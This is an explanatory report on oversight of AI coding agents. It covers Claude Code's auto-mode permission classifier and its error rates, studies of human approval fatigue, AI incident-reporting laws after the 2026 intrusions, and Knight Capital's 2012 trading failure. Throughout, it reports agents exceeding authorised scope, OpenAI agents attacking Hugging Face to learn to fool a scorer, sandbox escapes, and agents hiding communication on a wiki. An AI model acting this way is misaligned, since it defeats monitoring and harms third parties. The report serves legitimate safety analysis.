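In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to permit actions instead of the user. Since version 2.1.283, new interactive sessions start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Most actions never reach the classifier. The program automatically allows tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

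The classifier must determine what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. More than twenty default rules cover dangers such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company and disabling logs. A vague request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server, so the classifier should block that. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier towards approval, and removes tool output because attackers can hide instructions there. Without this information, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

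After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the decision. A mistaken block therefore usually results in one retry. To catch an agent that keeps trying new routes, the program stops it after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, and prompts the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

### Expected errors per thousand actions

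For its March report, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions and let through 17 per cent of the overeager ones, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. It also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

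The number of errors also depends on the share of actions that are dangerous. The table applies the rates of 0.4 and 17 per cent to three assumed values of that share.

| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions per 1,000 | False stops | Missed stops | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.0 | 0.17 | 17% |
| 1% | 10 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 68% |
| 5% | 50 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 92% |

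Even at the lowest share, a company whose agents take a million such actions a day would let about 170 dangerous ones through.

The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. If 1 per cent of actions are dangerous, adding the second stage avoids blocking about 80 harmless actions per thousand actions but lets through one more dangerous one. The second stage is worth adding only if letting a dangerous action through does less than about 77 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Deleting a production database does far more harm than 77 retries, so someone working on critical systems would want the stricter setting, which uses the first stage alone.

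The error rates were much higher in an independent test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The tasks came from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the permitted scope unclear. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of the 52 legitimate ones.

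Missing information explains most of this. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. Yang and colleagues added a statement of scope to each request, saying, for instance, that the agent may delete only one person's files from one project. On the same actions, this statement reduced the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier from 67 per cent to 8 per cent and its false-stop rate from 42 per cent to 2 per cent. Stronger models brought no consistent improvement. When the agents had the statement from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. However, the statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which real users' instructions seldom are.

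Some of the errors were failures of judgment. In one run where the scope was stated, the Codex reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

### Experiments with planted errors

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Letting either one veto a command would have stopped 89.6 per cent, so the human check would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

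Seeing more prompts made Anthropic's testers worse at blocking dangerous commands. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer declined in a similar way but started out fully reliable. Because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, fatigue can explain only a small part of their failure.

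The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who met the dangerous command early. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and reported no false-stop rate from this experiment. Its data from real use point the same way but are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which will help only if they read more carefully than the testers did.

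People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required. They took 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per decision.

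Two differences could explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a command. More than a third of the actions Yan described were also bad, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. A developer may see hundreds of harmless requests between two bad ones. Yan's result shows that people can make such decisions in seconds, but it probably overstates how well they would do in a normal working day.

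Another group in the same experiment set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Most participants preferred not to commit in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision to the moment of action, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40 per cent of overreaching actions. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable.

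Human review of AI agents' work can become slower and less thorough at the same time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. From the earlier to the later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also left 22 per cent fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The added hours were probably spent waiting in a queue rather than reviewing.

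Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, which suggests that the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the study did not plant errors in the code, and Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time, but this measure has the same ambiguity.

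Experts in other fields miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They often recognised a problem without changing their own rating. Judging a video is partly a matter of opinion, so the 44 per cent figure doesn't transfer to permission prompts. But expertise probably doesn't guarantee detection there either, and people who notice a problem may still not act on it.

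### Quick decisions with better evidence

More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the fact the decision depends on. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) demonstrates this with pairs of tasks in which the user's request and the agent's command are identical, but the tool behind the command is harmful in one and harmless in the other. Automated approvers that relied on the text blocked harmful and harmless versions alike. Giving them a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not mistaken blocks, while showing them the actual effects reduced both. The system that safely completed the largest number of dangerous tasks blocked only 1 per cent of the harmless versions.

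A short check can also be worthwhile if it is aimed at the right place. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that might contain one planted wrong figure. With one lookup, the reviewer caught a third of the errors and picked the faulty line about twice as often as random choice would. It caught all of them with nine lookups. The reviewer doesn't tire and its task had a definite right answer, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of thorough checking than about how people behave.

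The evidence that selecting cases improves decisions is weaker for human reviewers. In the remaining group of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven that overreached. This saved participants some time overall, although they spent about twelve seconds on each prompt instead of eight. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, no more than participants who were prompted for every action.

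Giving developers better evidence may matter more than giving them a shorter list to approve. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, less often approved four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to read diffs.

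Automatic review can cut the list much further than Yan's filter did. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those, which left three for the user. A person could spend five minutes on each and still finish in a sixth of the time that 720 quick approvals would take. However, users may come to trust the filter too much to look closely at anything. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes such over-reliance among developers at OpenAI, where an automated reviewer checks every internal pull request.

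## Legal reporting deadlines and the official response to the 2026 intrusions

On 4 December 2026, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to questions it had sent in October. Governments were the slowest layer of oversight in 2026, and most had no power to stop an AI system. By comparison, a developer answers a permission prompt in seconds, and OpenAI gives its on-call staff half an hour to rule out a severe alert.

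### Three sets of deadlines

Two American states and the European Union have set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents to a government.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or knowing enough to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware that the company's model was involved |
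| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 days for other harms |
| Who must be told | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Internal testing | Covered, but few incidents qualify | Covered, but few incidents qualify | Disputed |
| Power to order a stop | None | None | Can request restrictions, withdrawal or recall |

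The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a reportable incident narrowly. It covers death or injury after a company loses control of a model, or after someone gains unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only kind of incident that is reportable before it causes harm, and only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

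The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but sets a stricter deadline. The 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this deadline one of the law's marked departures from California's. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a smaller research model could fall outside them.

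The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets the time limits. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code allows two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

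### What the recipients can order

Neither state agency can order a company to stop anything. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also forbids large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so the requirement resembles a licence but is enforced with a fine.

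However, both states could enforce a company's own stop rule. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they respond to critical incidents, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. If OpenAI put its half-hour pause rule in that framework, ignoring the rule could violate state law. That risk may discourage companies from publishing such specific rules.

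The Commission has stronger powers. The current text on its *Article 93* page allows it to ask a provider to restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. But these measures apply to models on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that led the July intrusion. To reach an internal run, the Commission would probably have to request mitigation measures, which it can do only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company first, and Article 93 sets no time limit for any of these steps.

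### The deadlines applied to the July intrusions

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | −10 to −8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | −1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 0 |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic finds three intrusions by its models | 2 to 3 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses them | 9 |
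| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 12 |
| Week of 26 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | About 36 |
| 18 September | Google confirms intrusions by Gemini in May | 59 |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent escapes its sandbox | 61 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports the AI Office's requests for information | 85 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports plans for formal investigations | 136 |

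If the EU code applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had until 29 July to report its three incidents. Google, which learned of its case in late July, would have had until early August. All three may have met these deadlines without the public knowing, since the code requires only a confidential report. Neither the companies nor the Commission appears to have published the dates of any reports. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the original Euronews story and says that the AI Office sent its requests because the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient.

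The code's deadlines may not have applied, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, which still contains this exclusion. The intrusions all began in tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents.

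There are also good arguments that the Act does apply. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If the model was already on sale at the time, the exclusion would be hard to apply to those runs. A company that uses a model for its own work may also have put it into service, even if no customer can buy it. Under the code, companies should manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

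The Act's exclusion also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. That phrase seems to describe planned trials outside a laboratory, whereas these agents reached the real world by accident. The argument that the code covers development is probably stronger, though a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

California's deadline probably did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, since they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, and the test was of hacking rather than deception. But the state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*,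 that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August if California's law had applied, and on 23 July under New York's 72-hour deadline if that law had been in force.

All of these dates fall after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. A reporting period that began earlier would have left time to prevent the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of tracing the port sweep on 27 June, for example, a government would have known by 30 June, 11 days before agents first extracted Hugging Face's secrets. But agents moving through their own company's network had not yet caused any of the harms that the three sets of rules list. The EU code covers near-miss data only as part of a report on an incident that has already occurred. And in California or New York, officials could only have read such a report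 and passed it on.

### Incidents that governments learned of late

Some governments did not know that they had been targeted. Ortutay (2026) records in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public 98 days later, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that the company had taken too long to reveal it. Someone also made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

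Both governments learned the news informally, through a company executive and an outside lab. A faster ministry would have made no difference before then, because it had no information to act on. In the Australian case, however, OpenAI's own decision latency may have been partly responsible for the delay.

Another incident shows how little outsiders can learn about whether companies meet their reporting deadlines. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki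 but would not say when. Without that date, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed promptly, as EU rules intend, or only after the Reuters story prompted it to.

California's incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. The first public summary, with anonymous and aggregated figures, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

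### Where the official time went

The Commission could not enforce the duties for new general-purpose models until 2 August, which accounts for the first 12 days of its delay after OpenAI's disclosure. The duties had applied for a year, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the EU had postponed enforcement to give companies time to adapt.

The next 73 days are harder to explain. The Commission could now demand information, but the first public sign that it had done so was the Euronews report of 14 October. The AI Office spent some of this time reading what the companies had volunteered. It may also have had too few people. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that tracking the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" there. Public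 information does not show whether the delay was due to a shortage of staff, caution about the disputed exclusion or reluctance to confront two American companies.

Procedure explains most of the delay since mid-October. The companies had to answer and officials had to assess the answers, and these steps had taken at least 53 days by 6 December. The dispute over scope probably also lengthened this stage, because the Act would be weaker in the next incident if a court later threw out a case.

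Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI within about five weeks of the company's disclosure, less than half the time that passed before the AI Office's requests for information became public. The attorney general did not need to settle what the AI Act covers. But a subpoena, like a request for information, only begins an inquiry.

Political choice explains more of the American response than of the European one. Legislators in California and New York chose to require reports without creating any power to halt a system. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask about similar incidents, and according to Ryan it refused to answer. Their letter had no legal force, so they were limited by a lack of power, not by slow deliberation. In Europe, the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, according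 to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, so the postponement can't explain its slow response to the intrusions.

### The case for taking months

Anthropic and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack both revised their first accounts of what happened. A regulator who ruled in August would have relied on explanations that the investigators or the companies later dropped.

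Companies also have a right to defend themselves, and the Act's *Article 88* makes the Commission's exclusive power to enforce these rules subject to procedural guarantees. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* includes the recital that gives AI providers the same procedural rights companies have under the EU's 2019 product-safety regulation. That regulation gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority acts against it, but allows the authority to act first in urgent cases. The right to be heard could therefore account for about two weeks of the delay, but not for four months.

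Quick punishment could also make companies less willing to disclose. Anthropic and Google learned of their own cases only after OpenAI disclosed its failure. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. If the first companies to report received heavy fines within weeks, others might search their old transcripts less thoroughly.

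The harm from a wrong order depends on what the regulator orders. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a missed danger would cause $900 million of harm. If a needless product recall costs $100 million, the regulator should order it once the chance of real danger passes 10 per cent. If a needless two-week halt to one type of test costs $10 million, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Slow evidence-gathering makes sense before a recall or a fine, but it makes much less sense before a short, narrow halt that the company can easily reverse.

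The usual argument against patience is that an investigation can prevent only the next incident. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox again on 20 September, 49 days after the Commission gained its powers and more than three weeks before the Commission's questions became public. Even with ten working days for a hearing, the Commission could in principle have issued an order in mid-August if it had already completed the necessary evaluation.

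The regulator would also have had to choose the right order. OpenAI had upgraded its safeguards after July, but the September agent escaped through a different gap. A regulator who asked for quick repairs in August would probably have asked for much the same upgrades. Preventing the September escape would have required a broader order, such as barring agents from training with tools until the company had shown that its sandbox withstands attack. An order limited to hacking tests would not have covered OpenAI's agent, which escaped while training on an information-retrieval task.

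### Faster schemes and who can stop a run

The fastest official response on record came in July, when the UK AI Security Institute contained an incident in one hour because it was running the tests itself. The institute has no regulations to enforce, so it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop a run on OpenAI's machines.

The state laws require warnings within 24 hours only for imminent danger to life, and neither law gives the authority that receives the warning any new power to halt a model. The laws also set no deadline for passing reports on to other governments. New York's office may choose to share them with other government bodies, and California's officials may send them to the federal government.

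Employees can warn authorities faster than companies do. California protects staff who handle safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, but they need only share its contents with directors once a quarter, so it is little use during a run.

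Placing outside evaluators inside the companies could remove most of the reporting delay. In September, Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this access and that the company could not veto their reports. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November. Neither company appears to have given these evaluators stop authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most laboratories an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything.

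An outside evaluator with this kind of access, and with no stake in the test continuing, might still have seen agents moving through OpenAI's network on 27 June and questioned the on-call staff's advice. But if the staff had disagreed, the evaluator could only have written a report. Companies can also limit what evaluators see. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access to OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation was entirely at the company's discretion, which gave METR a reason to stay on good terms with it.

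Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a laboratory first publicly name the people who can stop its systems. An outside supervisor would later get stop authority by contract, and eventually by law. They point out that banking supervision also began with agreements among banks before statutes made it binding. They would count a stop authority as real only if someone had used it or tested it under independent observation. A contract could be in place much sooner than a law, but the company could decline to renew it after an unwelcome stop. Outside stop authority would help most where insiders know the facts but misjudge them or don't want to stop. It would not have stopped the Claude and Gemini intrusions while they were happening, because nobody inside or outside the companies knew about them.

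## Knight Capital's forty-five minutes in 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software sent unwanted orders to stock exchanges for about 45 minutes. Knight handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and a federal rule already required it to check orders against financial limits before sending them.

The most detailed record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order setting out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

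### How the old code came back

Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. A parent order to buy 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. The router needed a running count of the shares bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

An old function in the router, Power Peg, once counted the shares filled on each customer order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the exchanges had filled the customer's order.

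In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Knight meant to delete Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated it to activate the new function. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The flag now activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

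Another part of Knight's systems had a correct record of which customer orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

### From the first email to the stop

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 | It has sent 97 of these emails |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending unwanted orders |
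| About 9:35 | NYSE officials phone Knight |
| Not recorded | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which spreads the fault |
| 9:58 | NYSE trading volume peaks at about six times its recent average |
| About 10:15 | The 45 minutes end and volume is close to normal |

The order gives clock times only for the emails and the opening. The 9:35 call comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The volume figures come from Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced's analysis of NYSE data in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*.

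The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight averaged about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. When the orders stopped, it held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It was short by about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

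Accounts differ on how the episode ended. Dolfing (2019), a consultant who writes case studies of failed projects, reports that Knight's engineers shut SMARS down at 9:58. Dolfing also reports that the exchange's chief executive tried to reach Knight's chief executive, who was at home after knee surgery, before the exchange contacted Knight's chief information officer. This would clearly show slow escalation, but the only source Dolfing lists is the SEC order, which contains none of these details. A stop at 9:58 would also mean that the episode lasted 28 minutes, not 45. The Journal's sources said that the NYSE phoned several times and then decided to shut Knight off, whereas the SEC order says that Knight itself stopped sending orders.

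### Why 97 emails were not enough

Fujitsu's *Your company can see faster than it can act* (2026), a post on the technology company's blog, presents Knight as a case of decision latency. According to the post, staff had a warning for 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, and did nothing. If the 97 emails count as a signal that staff had received, Knight's decision latency was about two and a quarter hours.

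The emails were weaker warnings than this interpretation suggests. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and recipients generally did not read such messages as they arrived. Nobody was waiting for approval to act on them. They were also hard to interpret. An engineer who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier might have wondered why it appeared in an error from a live server on the day of a software launch, but most recipients would probably have seen a harmless error about a disabled function. The SEC calls the emails a "potential opportunity" to find the fault, which seems right. Before the market opened, the main problem was missing information.

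The emails named both the router and the old function, so they would have been most useful after 9:30, when staff were looking for the cause, but nobody used them. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* cites two people briefed on the matter who said Knight's staff searched through eight sets of software before they found the fault.

### A repair that spread the fault

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that within minutes of the opening, some Knight employees and exchange officials sent Knight's managers alarmed messages about the trading. Senior staff also saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, an internal account where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where this one was coming from.

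Knight's main risk-monitoring screen made this harder. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to memorize them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and the figures it showed that morning were inaccurate.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left Power Peg to handle flagged orders on those servers too. The order does not give the team's reasoning, but removing the latest change is a common response to a fault that appears on launch day.

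Missing information mattered more than latency, so a faster chain of command would not have been enough on its own. If the team had made the same bad repair at 9:35, the fault would have spread sooner and the loss would probably have been larger. If they had known that one server lacked the new code, they could have disconnected that server instead, without working any faster.

But Knight could have stopped the orders without finding the fault, by disconnecting the router from the market and looking for the cause afterwards. Its staff instead tried to diagnose the system while it was live, and Knight had no pre-authorised procedure for disconnecting it. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC's order does not record whether anyone asked for a halt and failed to get approval, so there is no good evidence that lack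 of authority or unwillingness to stop caused the delay.

There was probably some decision latency too. The trading continued for about 40 minutes after the exchange's first call, and the exchange had to keep calling. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him.

### What an earlier halt would have saved

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. The table shows what a halt would have saved if the loss had grown at that constant rate, and if it had grown with the square of the time elapsed.

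| Halt after | Loss at a constant rate | Saved | Loss if it grew with the square of time | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million | $454 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $358 million | $23 million | $437 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million | $91 million | $369 million |

The constant rate is a simplification that probably understates the savings. NYSE volume was only 12 per cent above average in the first minute but more than double the average by the third, and it kept climbing until it peaked at 9:58. The failed repair also added seven more faulty servers at some point. The second calculation is inexact too, because volume fell after the peak.

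Most of the loss also seems to have come later, when Knight unwound its positions. Popper (2012) explains in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the trades had pushed up many share prices and that Knight then had to sell at lower ones. A smaller position would have been easier to sell without moving prices, which is another reason to think an early halt would have saved more than the constant rate implies. Wagner (2012) reports in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that Knight first put the loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million.

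Little of the damage was reversible. The exchange cancelled trades only where the price had moved at least 30 per cent from the start of trading, which applied to six of the 140 securities it reviewed. For the rest, the harm was done almost as soon as each trade went through. Five days later, Knight sold most of the company to a group of investors for $400 million to stay in business.

A false stop would have been cheap by comparison. Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million, or roughly $0.7 million per trading hour. After 20 minutes, with $256 million of further losses still avoidable, the stopping rule would have favoured closing the whole firm for an hour if there was more than about a 0.3 per cent chance that the trading was out of control. Even if lost customers made a false stop ten times as expensive, the threshold would have been under 3 per cent. By then the exchange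 had called and senior staff had seen the positions, so the probability was far above either figure.

### Checks before orders leave the firm

The SEC adopted the market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. It requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have two kinds of financial control. One must reject any order that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The other must stop orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

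The rule in effect requires monitoring that blocks orders, with the response authorised in advance. Suppose a firm sets itself a limit of $200 million, holds positions worth $150 million and has $49 million of orders waiting at exchanges. Its systems must automatically refuse a new $2 million order, whatever the reason for it, because the total could reach $201 million.

Knight had some controls of this type, but not where the fault occurred. It checked customers' orders before they entered SMARS, and the 212 orders were legitimate. The excess arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those entering. A cap on order prices did not apply because Knight had received these orders before the market opened. Knight's position limits for trading groups did not count orders that exchanges had not yet filled.

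The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had no automatic control to halt trading when the account exceeded it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so such a control would have halted trading almost at once. Even if the positions had grown fifty times more slowly at first, it would have done so within a minute. A firm-wide limit would have had to be higher to allow normal business, but at the average rate the positions would have reached even a $100 million limit in 41 seconds. Knight already had an automatic shutdown of this kind for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

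The rule did not ensure compliance. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not review its other controls, much as OpenAI later repaired its package server without dealing with the agents that had exploited it. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, the agency's first penalty under the rule.

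Brokers also had a commercial reason to keep checks light, because each check slightly delays an order. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 people and companies in the industry. Most of the trading firms interviewed that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time, and two-thirds of those trading with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. The order does not cite speed as Knight's motive. The rule is still in force, according to the compliance software company DFIN (2026), but FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Market Access* that it continued to find firms without adequate limits.

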